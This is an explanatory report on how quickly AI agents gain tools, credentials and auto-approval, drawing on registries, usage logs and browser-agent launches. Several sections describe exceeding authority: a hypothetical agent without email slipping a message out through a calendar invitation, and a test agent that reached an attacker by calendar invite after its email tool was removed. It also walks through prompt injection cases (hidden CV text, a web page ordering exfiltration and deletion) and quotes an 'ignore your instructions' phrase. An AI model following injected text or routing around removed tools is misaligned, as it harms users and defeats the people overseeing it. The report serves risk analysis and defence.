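# How fast AI agents gain permission to act, and how that changes the severity of attacks

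## What AI agents are permitted to do, and what decides the damage

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or controlling a web browser. Most agents today consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and software that passes the model's requests to other programs and returns the results. People use agents to write software, answer email, book travel and deal with customers. For that work, they give agents access to files, accounts, money and sometimes machinery. If someone tricks an agent or it makes a mistake, it can do only as much harm as that access allows.

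The word "agent" has no settled definition. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, said so in a submission to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and saw this as a healthy sign because developers are still trying out very different designs. For its measurements, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools for taking actions as an agent.

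### Tools, credentials and approval settings

A tool is a function that a model can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025), which the US standards agency NIST wrote after a workshop with about 140 experts, sorts tools by purpose into perception, reasoning and action. A web search is a perception tool, and a calculator is a reasoning tool. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email, paying a bill or moving a robotic arm.

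In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) also distinguishes tools by the environment they work in. Some tools have a narrow purpose, such as one that can only transfer cryptocurrency. General-purpose tools work in an open environment, such as a web browser or a command line (the text window from which a user can run any program on a computer), and so allow many kinds of action. An agent with only a few tools may therefore be able to do almost everything its user could.

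An agent's permission is what it is technically able and allowed to do. This depends on its tools and also on its credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that make other systems accept its requests. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool if the user turns it on, through a browser tool with the user's login, or through a tool for running code with the right access token. The browser tool can't open the files without the login.

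Approval settings determine which of an agent's steps need a person's approval. Auto-approve lets an agent act without asking its user to confirm each step. Even partial auto-approval can permit more than it appears to. For example, a standing rule that lets an agent run any Python program without asking is close to permission to run anything, because a Python program can do nearly anything.

Manual approval also limits agents less than it might seem. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran a controlled test in which a research vendor replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% refused the command, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The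 testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Working in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose may have made the testers careless, but the decline over a session is consistent with how people ordinarily click through warnings.

### One hidden instruction in three systems

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes recruiting software that uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate puts invisible text in a CV telling the model to approve the application for interview, and the model does. The attack works because the model receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one run of text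 and predicts what comes next, with no internal marker separating instructions from data. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this. Attackers are also moving from crude "ignore your instructions" text to subtler methods. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people by making a bad request look reasonable.

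Suppose a supplier's web page contains an instruction, in invisible text, to find any passwords or bank details, send them to an outside address, and then delete the stored files. Three companies each ask an AI system to summarise the page, and all three systems try to follow the instruction.

At one company, the system is a chatbot that can only reply. It can't search a mailbox or delete anything, so the worst result is a bad answer. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a comparable case, in which an assistant recommends the wrong apartment because the listing contained an injection. A bad answer can cost money, but only if somebody acts on it.

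Another company uses an assistant that can read and send email. It can search the inbox, find a bank statement and mail it to the attacker, but it cannot follow the order to delete files because it has no tool for that. OWASP, a security organisation whose risk list many software developers follow, describes nearly the same attack in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, on an assistant that was only meant to summarise mail. OWASP suggests a tool that cannot send, a login that only allows reading, or a rule that the user must press "send". Each remedy removes a different part of the agent's permission, and any of them would have stopped the theft.

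The last company runs an agent with a command line, auto-approve switched on and a key that can delete the firm's cloud storage. The agent can send out any secrets it finds and then erase the files. The data is gone if the key also covers the backups, but if they sit under a separate account, the firm may lose a day restoring the files.

The model made the same error each time. Anthropic concludes in its submission that buyers usually ask whether an attacker can compromise a model, when it would be more productive to ask how far the damage would extend. According to David C, if a system acts on a model's output, the worst an injection can do is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes prompt injection as a way to borrow the agent's authority, and text filters that leave that authority unchanged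 as treating only a symptom.

### Reversibility and blast radius

Two properties of an agent's action explain most of the difference in how much damage it does. One is reversibility, or whether anyone can undo the action. If an agent ruins a paragraph in a private document, the owner can restore yesterday's copy, but if it posts that paragraph publicly, people may read it before the owner deletes it.

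A destructive action deletes, damages, spends or discloses something and is hard or impossible to undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Even with a good backup, restoring a whole file also erases whatever a colleague added after the agent's mistake.

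Such actions are widely available to agents. Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 tools on a five-step scale whose lowest step is for tools that only read. They placed 203 tools above that step, including 115 on the highest. These grades are drafts and may be too lenient. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant, 67 went up, six went down and 75 stayed the same. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy looked at actual use and classed only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls as irreversible. The two studies used different samples and definitions, but their findings are compatible, because an agent can have a dangerous tool for months and rarely use it. The tool would still be available during an attack.

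The other property is blast radius, which is how many systems, accounts, people or objects one incident can reach. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives the example of a message that reaches far more people when it is sent to all employees instead of one person. A leaked password does more harm in a thousand inboxes than in one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) traces an agent's blast radius to its credentials, file permissions and network connections, and to any other service that will act on its behalf. A written warning to the agent does not remove any of this access. Access that the agent never needs in normal work also adds to the blast radius, because an attacker can use it.

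How much an action affects and how easily it can be undone vary separately. An agent that shifts every employee's calendar by an hour affects the whole company, but an administrator may fix it within hours. The money from a single transfer to a thief may never be recovered, even though the transfer affects only one account.

### Attacks, accidents and exceeded authority

In an attack, somebody intends to cause harm. The attacker may be the person running the agent, or an outsider who plants an injection to redirect it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) separates these cases by whether the operator intended harm.

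In an accident, no one intends harm, and the agent tries to do what its user asked but gets it wrong. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent that misread a file path and erased a user's entire home directory.

An agent exceeds its authority when it does something its permissions allow but its user did not authorise. Anthropic's submission describes a hypothetical agent without email access that gets a message out by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The agent is permitted to edit the calendar, and no software has malfunctioned. Anthropic criticises official US security guidance for having no category for this, because the guidance assumes that either an outside attacker or a human misusing the system is to blame. Exceeding authority can be hard to distinguish from an accident. An agent told to delete "all emails from the last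 month and all emails from a specific person" might delete both sets when the user wanted to delete only that person's emails from the last month, which could count as either.

Accidental damage and prompt injection are still worth separating because their remedies differ. Better models may make fewer mistakes, such as misreading file paths, without becoming much harder to deceive. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, treats the two as separate safety problems and worries more about injection.

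In all three cases, however, the same permissions determine the maximum possible damage. If a key can delete a storage account, the account can be lost to a thief, a typing error or an agent's misplaced initiative. OWASP's definition of excessive agency reflects this by covering damaging actions regardless of what caused the model to go wrong. The cause does affect how close the damage is likely to come to the maximum. An accident usually affects something near the task at hand, while a competent attacker looks for the most valuable thing within reach.

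### Severity and frequency

Severity is the damage one incident does. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of use, such as per thousand tasks. Better training can lower the rate while wider permissions raise the severity, so a single figure for "risk" does not show which of the two has changed.

Security tests of agents mostly report how often attacks succeed, which does not measure severity. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) instead grades the worst action in each test run on a seven-level scale, from no harm to a chain of escalating harmful actions. One defence marked outside text as data, which was meant to make the model ignore any instructions in it. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, this cut the attackers' success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs that reached the top two levels rose from one to three. With only about 50 runs each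 with and without the defence, that increase could easily be chance.

Another defence removed the agent's email tool, and the recorded attack success rate fell to zero. In one run, however, the agent still sent the attacker's message by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark checked only for emails, so it counted the run as safe.

### How permissions widened

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only return text. Language models with access to web pages soon followed, and in February 2023 *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) demonstrated attacks on them, including one that used an instruction planted in the middle of a Wikipedia article. A month later OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE (2023) noted that a retailer could use them to let the chatbot place orders for customers.

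Each such connection needed its own custom software until 25 November 2024, when Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) announced an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. With the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a developer can write a connection once and offer it to many agents. Volunteers built connections sooner than the large companies did. Stein found an unofficial MCP connection to Google Calendar dated 5 December 2024, ten days after the release, while Anthropic and OpenAI added ready-made calendar tools to their own chatbots in April and August 2025, respectively. Stein estimates that action tools rose from 27% of MCP tool use at the start to 65% by February 2026.

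Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's machine, spread during 2025. At first, Claude Code asked its user before each action unless told otherwise. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default instead for new sessions on most of its subscription plans.

Browser agents, which can click and type on websites where the user is already logged in, also arrived in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) reported that Perplexity's Comet was already available when OpenAI launched Atlas that October. Atlas paused for confirmation before a purchase. OpenAI has since retired Atlas and moved its browsing functions into ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent.

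Robots are the least documented step. NIST's August 2025 list of tools that an agent might control included robotic arms, laboratory equipment and robots in open environments. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a group of customer requests to move containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory, though it could not tell whether any real robot had carried them out.

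## How fast agents gain the power to act: tool registries and usage logs

No one keeps a central record of the permissions that AI agents hold. Researchers estimate them mainly from public registries, where developers publish tools for agents, and from usage logs, where AI companies record what agents did. The registries cover tools for many companies' models but don't show who uses the tools, and each log usually covers only one company's customers.

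Growth in tool registries or usage logs can mean that people are running more agents or that each agent can do more, and only the second makes attacks more severe. The largest growth figures are mostly for the number of tools and installations, so they have less bearing on severity than they seem to.

### Counting public tools

The largest registry study, Stein's, covers November 2024 to February 2026. Agents reach MCP tools through MCP servers, small programs that each offer one or more tools, usually for a single service such as GitHub or PayPal. Stein searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for MCP servers that at least one user had starred, and added servers from a registry called Smithery. This produced 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, entries without stars, documentation, and unrelated code left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

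There were too many tools to label by hand, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each description and decided whether the tool was for perception, reasoning or action. To check its labels, 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning each classified 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and they agreed with it 81% of the time. Deciding whether a server was general-purpose proved harder, and six people agreed with the model on 72% of servers. Stein also reports Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among raters, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.7 for the action label but only 0.3 for the general-purpose label.

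The main results, all from Stein, are:

| Measure | Start of period | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
| Monthly server downloads | 0.08 million (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads from registered companies' servers | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
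| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |

The number of public tools rose 36-fold in 13 months. This is growth in supply, and it doesn't mean a typical agent could do 36 times as much. Two developers who each publish a calendar tool add two tools to the count without giving agents anything new to do. The rate is also approximate, because the study dates every tool by the day its server first appeared. If a developer added a tool later, the study counts it too early, which makes growth look slower than it was. The study also misses servers that their owners deleted before the search, which makes growth look faster.

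The change in the kind of tool people download matters more for severity. Action tools were 36% of published tools, but by the end they made up 65% of downloads. General-purpose servers stayed at about 21% of published servers while their share of downloads rose. People increasingly chose the more powerful tools, while the mix of tools on offer changed much less.

According to Stein, 94% of general-purpose downloads were for servers that can act, for example by controlling a browser or running any code. Permissions for these servers are harder to define. A user who allows a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency knows roughly what could go wrong, but a browser tool can fetch either a file the user needs or malware.

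Payment servers grew about 34-fold and tools overall grew 36-fold, so payments seem to have kept pace with the rest of the registry. Some payment servers send money through an established company such as Stripe, while others move cryptocurrency directly, which leaves less chance of recovering it.

To estimate the stakes of agents' tasks, Stein matched tools to occupations and used a US government survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration, but in finance many matched high-stakes jobs. The registry also held a few tools for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones. The survey rates whole occupations, however, so a tool that can erase a company's database may count as medium-stakes because systems administrators use it.

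Agents also increasingly help write the tools. The share of servers with traces of an AI coding agent in their first month rose from 6% of those created in January 2025 to 62% of those created in February 2026. Stein looked for signs such as a coding agent's automatic signature, so these figures miss AI help that leaves no trace. Part of the increase may come from developers switching to agents that add signatures. If agents start making tools on the spot and never publish them, a registry will no longer be a useful guide to the tools agents use.

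### Why downloads are not uses

The usage figures come from npm and PyPI, two sites from which programmers install software. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download records. Download counts also measure installations rather than use. A developer who installs a browser server once and uses it daily for a year adds one download, while a company that installs the same server on a fresh virtual machine for each job may add thousands.

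The study credits each download of a server to every tool on it. If one person installs a browser server with 20 action tools and another installs a search server with one perception tool, the study counts 21 tool downloads, 95% of them for action tools, even if neither person ever uses any of the tools. Servers that bundle many action tools can therefore greatly raise the action share.

A few servers also dominate the totals. On npm, the top 13 accounted for 79% of downloads, so the results would change noticeably if the model mislabelled one or two of them. Some of the rise in action tools may be due to the success of a few products, such as Microsoft's Playwright server for controlling a browser.

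The data include no private tools. A bank that connects an agent to its own payment system, for example, has no reason to publish that tool. The download data also leave out many remotely run servers and the ready-made connections that people switch on inside ChatGPT or Claude. Stein treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do, and notes that higher-stakes tools may exist in private systems. Smithery's usage records offer a partial check on the mix of tools. Between January and August 2025, software and IT tools made up 80% of uses on Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads on npm and PyPI.

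The shift towards action tools is probably real. It was even larger among servers from registered companies, but those servers account for more than half of all downloads, so they are hardly an independent check. The 65% figure is a rough estimate of what people install, and the share of agents' actions that change something could be much higher or lower.

### What users let Claude do

Logs can fill some of this gap. Anthropic's February 2026 study drew on 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies build products on Claude. The calls came from thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't reliably link one call to the next, so it judged each action alone. The study also used Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic could follow from start to finish. Privacy rules prevented staff from reading the conversations, so Claude classified them.

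New Claude Code users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic attributes the gradual rise to growing trust, and partly to users changing a default they disliked. But the data only include people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before publication. Users who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to use auto-approve from the start.

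Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise the agent but do it differently. Users who have turned approval off have to watch the agent and interrupt it themselves, which users who approve every step seldom need to do.

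That explanation is plausible, but interrupting is a weak defence against destructive actions. A user who can stop an hour of misguided work after ten minutes probably can't stop a deletion that takes one second. The five most common reasons for interrupting also didn't include Claude being about to do something harmful. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

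The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the months of the study, so most people were not leaving Claude alone for longer. The increase was in the longest turns, which reflect the most ambitious uses. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then slipped. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

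Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11% of these stops were to get approval before acting. Stopping may prevent some accidents, but it depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty. An agent that has accepted an attacker's instructions as genuine may not stop.

### Eight thousand irreversible actions

On the public API, Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The true figure is therefore probably below 73%, although some customers may review their agents' work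 later, where Anthropic can't see it.

Human involvement also fell as tasks became harder. It was 87% for minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for high-complexity ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step takes more effort when there are more steps. The drop means that agents get the least supervision on tasks where a person would find it hardest to spot a mistake.

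Irreversible actions made up 0.8% of the 998,481 calls in the sample, or about 8,000 calls, and the sample is only part of Anthropic's traffic. If customers made ten times as many calls and the share stayed the same, there would be ten times as many irreversible actions.

Most of those 8,000 actions were probably minor, since Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. They are also probably spread unevenly across agents. An agent that replies to customers may do something irreversible in every task, while one that edits code whose earlier versions are all saved may never do so.

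Severity depends more on how many irreversible actions happened without a person involved, which the published figures don't show. About 27% of all calls had no apparent human involvement. If the same share applied to irreversible actions, roughly 2,200 of those in the sample would have had none. The number would be lower if customers guard such actions more closely, and higher if routine emails usually go out unattended.

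Some actions that look dangerous are also simulated. Anthropic had Claude score each action for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Among the published examples, the group with the highest average risk score involved hiding code that steals access keys, and Anthropic believes that many such actions were security tests. Another group involved trading cryptocurrency with little human direction, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades took place.

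### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. One piece of evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly from October to January. If better models had been the only cause, the length should have jumped with each release. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

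The study also compares its turn lengths with an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures measure different things, since METR's is the time a person would need and the turn length is the time Claude ran. If Claude finished a five-hour human task in half an hour, for example, a 42-minute turn at the same rate would contain about seven hours of human work.

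A 50% success rate is also a poor standard for what a model can "handle" when failure has serious consequences, so a user may be sensible to give an agent less freedom than METR's figure might seem to justify. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 compendium of definitions and measures, distinguishes autonomy (how far an agent acts without its user) from capability (how well it performs on tests) and observes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests. Such evaluations can't show how much freedom people actually give their agents.

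The overhang probably exists, but nobody has measured its size well. It matters here because permissions can widen without a new model. A company or user can reduce the overhang in an afternoon by changing a setting.

### Changes since February 2026

In June, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user instruction set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Novices at a task got about five actions per instruction, and experts about 12.

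The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying programs and running live systems, rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Mistakes during deployment can be more severe because they can affect customers at once, while a colleague may catch a mistake in draft code before anyone uses it. The Anthropic study leaves out sessions that run without a person at the keyboard, where an approval prompt would help least, though it describes them as a substantial share of activity.

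Anthropic reported in August that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let Claude Code run certain commands without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. In Anthropic's breakdown, 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python or JavaScript. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

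In the same August post, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions began with full auto-approve, meaning permission prompts were switched off. That is between February's figures of 20% for new users and over 40% for the most experienced, so it doesn't show that full auto-approve had become more common. The clearest growth was in partial permissions, which users add one at a time and may forget about. Users are also more careful with plans than with individual permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of the requests.

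Anthropic then changed the default settings itself. According to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code previously asked for approval before every file change and command by default. Auto mode, which replaces most of these requests with an automated check, became available as a preview in March and to everyone in July. It became the default for many Claude Code users in August, and in October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on the same subscription plans.

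This makes later figures harder to compare with earlier ones. People who worked without approval prompts before August had usually chosen to, whereas many who did so afterwards had just kept the default. A graph of sessions without manual approval would therefore jump in August even if nobody's trust in Claude had changed. The jump also wouldn't mean an equal rise in full auto-approve, because the automated check can still block an action.

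Written instructions can loosen oversight too. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, and developers often copy skills from each other. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) estimates that, of 1.53 million English-language skills on GitHub, about one in 17 tells the agent to act with less human control, for instance by not asking for confirmation. The estimate is rough, because the classifier used missed about 40% of such instructions in a test. A skill can remove a safeguard that exists only as a written instruction, but it can't give an agent a tool it lacks.

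### What deployers report

Surveys of people who deploy agents give a more cautious impression. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners, including 86 with agents already in use, and interviewed 20. According to Stein's summary, 68% restrict their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes.

A ten-step limit would still allow the average instruction in Claude Code, which sets off about ten actions, though the two studies may count steps differently. Limiting steps also does little to limit damage, because an agent with the right credentials can delete a database in one step. It does help against long chains of errors and against attacks that need many steps to find something valuable.

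*Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 138 practitioner conference talks from September 2024 to September 2025. Speakers described starting agents on simple tasks and expanding their autonomy in stages. When companies automated a whole process, they often used a fixed workflow that left the agent few choices. Conference speakers may be more careful than average, or may at least describe their more careful projects.

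Software practitioners also say they set firm limits on what agents may do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Participants were fairly comfortable giving agents limited, low-risk access, but much more reluctant to allow destructive actions, access to sensitive data or anything outside the task. How closely they checked the agent depended partly on how much they trusted it and how much time they had.

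People don't always act on what they say about permissions. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who keeps approving requests may be tired rather than content, which is consistent with the 97% approval rate in Claude Code. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

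Still, the surveys and the logs may both be right, because they cover different people. Pan and colleagues asked about agents that organisations build and run, often for finance or corporate services. Claude Code's figures come largely from individuals using a ready-made agent on their own computers. A company might limit its customer-service agent to ten steps while its programmers use auto-approve all day. If so, the programmers' machines could be the larger danger, especially when they store credentials for the company's systems.

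### Security vendors' counts

Companies that sell security software also publish counts of agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) quotes one vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The same vendor reports that security teams see only about a third of the AI in their organisations. Vendors benefit when customers believe they have many hidden agents, and the developers whose machines the vendors scan may not be typical.

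Agents are also difficult to count. They often keep a connection to a remote service open and run commands, but so do ordinary software installers. Canale and Soulis built harmless programs that behaved like agents but connected to a service with no AI, and two simple detection rules flagged every one of them. Their own detector also checks which service a program contacts, and it avoided those false alarms. However, it detected an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan out of three. They tested 12 artificial agents on a single computer, so the exact error rates may not apply elsewhere, but a vendor's count could be far too high or far too low.

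Even an accurate count would help little in estimating severity. An installed MCP server might only search public documentation, or it might control a company's cloud account. Estimating how much damage an attacker could do with a server requires knowing its credentials and approval settings.

### Where registries and logs agree and differ

Software work is the largest category in both kinds of evidence. It accounts for 67% of Stein's tools, 90% of server downloads, and nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies, programming made up 58% of the text that models processed, according to a 2025 study by Aubakirova and Midha that Stein cites. All these sources probably overstate software's share somewhat. Programmers are the main users of npm and PyPI, and coding tasks take many tool calls, so they turn up more often in a random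 sample of calls.

However, slightly more than half of the calls in Anthropic's sample came from outside software engineering, so The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is an overstatement. No other field had more than a few percent of the calls, but these smaller fields include finance and customer service, where an agent's mistake is more likely to affect someone outside the company.

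The evidence also shows that people are giving agents more freedom. Registries show a shift towards tools that can act, while logs show more standing permissions and, for a time, longer turns. Each change makes the other more dangerous, since auto-approve adds little danger to an agent that can only search the web, and a powerful tool is easier to control when somebody really checks each use.

By February 2026 about two-thirds of tool downloads were for action tools, yet fewer than one call in a hundred appeared irreversible. The two figures are compatible because most actions are small changes, such as file edits, that a user can undo. Anthropic published no earlier figure for the irreversible share, so it could have been rising or falling while the number of action tools grew.

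Usage logs give a reasonable idea of what an agent is likely to damage by mistake, because accidents mostly happen during ordinary work. Tool registries are a better guide to attacks. Attackers look for whatever is most valuable, so the spread of powerful tools matters more than how often people use them. Both sources lack information about credentials. For example, a registry can show that thousands of people installed a browser-control tool, but not whether their browsers were logged in to test accounts or to a company's bank account.

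## AI browsers and robots: launches, withdrawals and numbers in use

An agent working in someone's everyday browser can usually use every account that person is logged in to, so browsers are one case where it is fairly easy to infer which accounts an agent can use. Launch posts and help pages show when each browser agent could first act and which actions needed the user's permission. Reliable figures on how many people use these agents are much rarer.

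| Product | First acted for users | Public user figure |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | 9 July 2025 | "Millions" by October 2025, including people who never used the agent |
| Claude's Chrome extension | August 2025, as a small trial | 6 million by spring 2026 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 21 October 2025 | None specific to the browser |
| Copilot in Microsoft Edge | October 2025, as a limited preview | None specific to the agent |
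| Chrome auto browse | 28 January 2026 | None specific to the feature |

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) gives larger numbers, listing 50 million users for Atlas and 2.4 million for Comet. Those figures count the paying customers of ChatGPT and Perplexity, many of whom may never have opened the browsers. The figure of 6 million for Claude's extension comes from the Chrome Web Store and is closer to a count of the product's own users, although someone can install an extension and never let it click on anything.

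Websites can't easily fill the gap by counting the agents that visit them. Wang and colleagues sent seven browser agents to a test site protected by Cloudflare's free bot controls. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which identifies itself, and the other six finished their tasks. The researchers' own detector, which looks at typing, scrolling and mouse movements, recognised all seven, but they had trained it on the same agents and the same test site.

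### What people asked Comet to do

Perplexity, an AI search company, first offered its Comet browser to subscribers paying $200 a month and some people on a waiting list. It opened the browser to $20-a-month subscribers on 13 August 2025 and to everyone else on 2 October. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of agents on the market, gave Comet its highest autonomy rating. Once a user started a task, Comet ran without the approval steps that ChatGPT's agent had for sensitive operations. The index found no published safety tests of Comet as an agent. Even when a user gives an agent permission to use an account, the website may object. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent while shopping.

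The best usage data also comes from Perplexity. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analyses hundreds of millions of requests made in Comet between 9 July and 22 October 2025. The researchers counted a request as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as a calendar, so web searches were excluded. To find out what people wanted done, they used software to classify all the agentic requests made by 100,000 of the agent's users.

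Productivity work, such as editing documents and managing accounts or email, made up 36% of agentic requests, and learning and research made up 21%. The most common single tasks were help with exercises, at 9.4%, and summarising research, at 6.7%. Actions that could cost somebody money or privacy were less common:

| Task | Share of agentic requests |
|---|---|
| Change account settings or profiles | 4.33% |
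| Complete job applications | 2.31% |
| Add goods to a shopping cart | 1.77% |
| Delete emails or unsubscribe | 1.75% |
| Send social media or text messages | 1.39% |
| Send emails | 0.55% |
| Book flights or other transport | 0.26% |
| Buy or sell stocks | 0.18% |

Buying goods was too rare to appear in the published breakdown, so it made up less than about 0.45% of agentic requests. People asked Comet to fill a cart at least four times as often as they asked it to pay.

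The smallest shares are unreliable. In a check, the software chose the right task for 81% of 1,000 labelled requests, and an error rate of that size could easily double or halve a share of 0.18%. Perplexity also withheld the total number of agentic requests, so outsiders can't convert these shares into counts.

The websites an agent visits matter more for attacks than the tasks it performs. Email services accounted for 11% of agentic requests, Google Docs and related programs for 12%, and LinkedIn for 9%. People use these sites while logged in, and the pages contain text that other people wrote, so even a request for a summary can expose the agent to prompt injection.

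Use grew quickly after Comet opened to everyone. Half of all agentic requests in the 15-week study came in its last three weeks. Yang and colleagues report that the average user in the July group made nine times as many agentic requests as the average user in the October group. Most of that difference may be because the July group had access for about five times as long. Per day of access, the July group's average would be less than twice the October group's.

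Five of the 2025 study's six authors worked for Perplexity. PPC Land, a marketing news site, raised the same conflict of interest about a later study by some of the same authors, which found that Perplexity's newer agent outperformed its older assistant. The conflict is less troubling for the 2025 study's task shares than it would be for a claim about how well Comet works, because the shares don't obviously flatter the product. The study excludes business customers, so it doesn't show what Comet did inside companies.

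The data also end just before Perplexity replaced the agent. The Comet agent in the study worked on one website at a time. On 23 October, Perplexity began rolling out a new agent that could work across several tabs, and every user had it by 6 November.

### How OpenAI withdrew Atlas

Atlas had stricter limits than Comet. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the Atlas agent could open tabs, click, and order groceries, but it could not run code, download files, install extensions, or access other programs or files on the computer. It paused on sensitive sites, such as bank websites, to make sure the user was watching. Users could run it logged out of their accounts, and parents could turn it off for their children. Anyone with a Mac could use the browser, but only some paying customers had the agent at first.

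An update can let an agent affect more without changing any of these rules. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes for 24 February 2026 describe an update that made the agent more persistent at tedious jobs, such as going through hundreds of emails. Its access to the mailbox did not change, but an error or an injected instruction early in such a job could now affect more messages.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that Atlas would stop working on 9 August, giving users about 30 days to save their data. The browser therefore lasted a little over nine and a half months. SC Media, a security trade publication, reported a lifespan of 20 months, but that would put the launch in late 2024, almost a year before OpenAI released it.

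SC Media also called Atlas "vulnerability-plagued", and security problems may have contributed to its closure, but there is better evidence for a commercial decision. OpenAI's public explanation was about the product. BGR reported that OpenAI had struggled to get people to switch browsers, and that Atlas never got beyond the Mac, although the launch post had promised versions for Windows and phones. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) described the closure as part of a wider cut to side projects.

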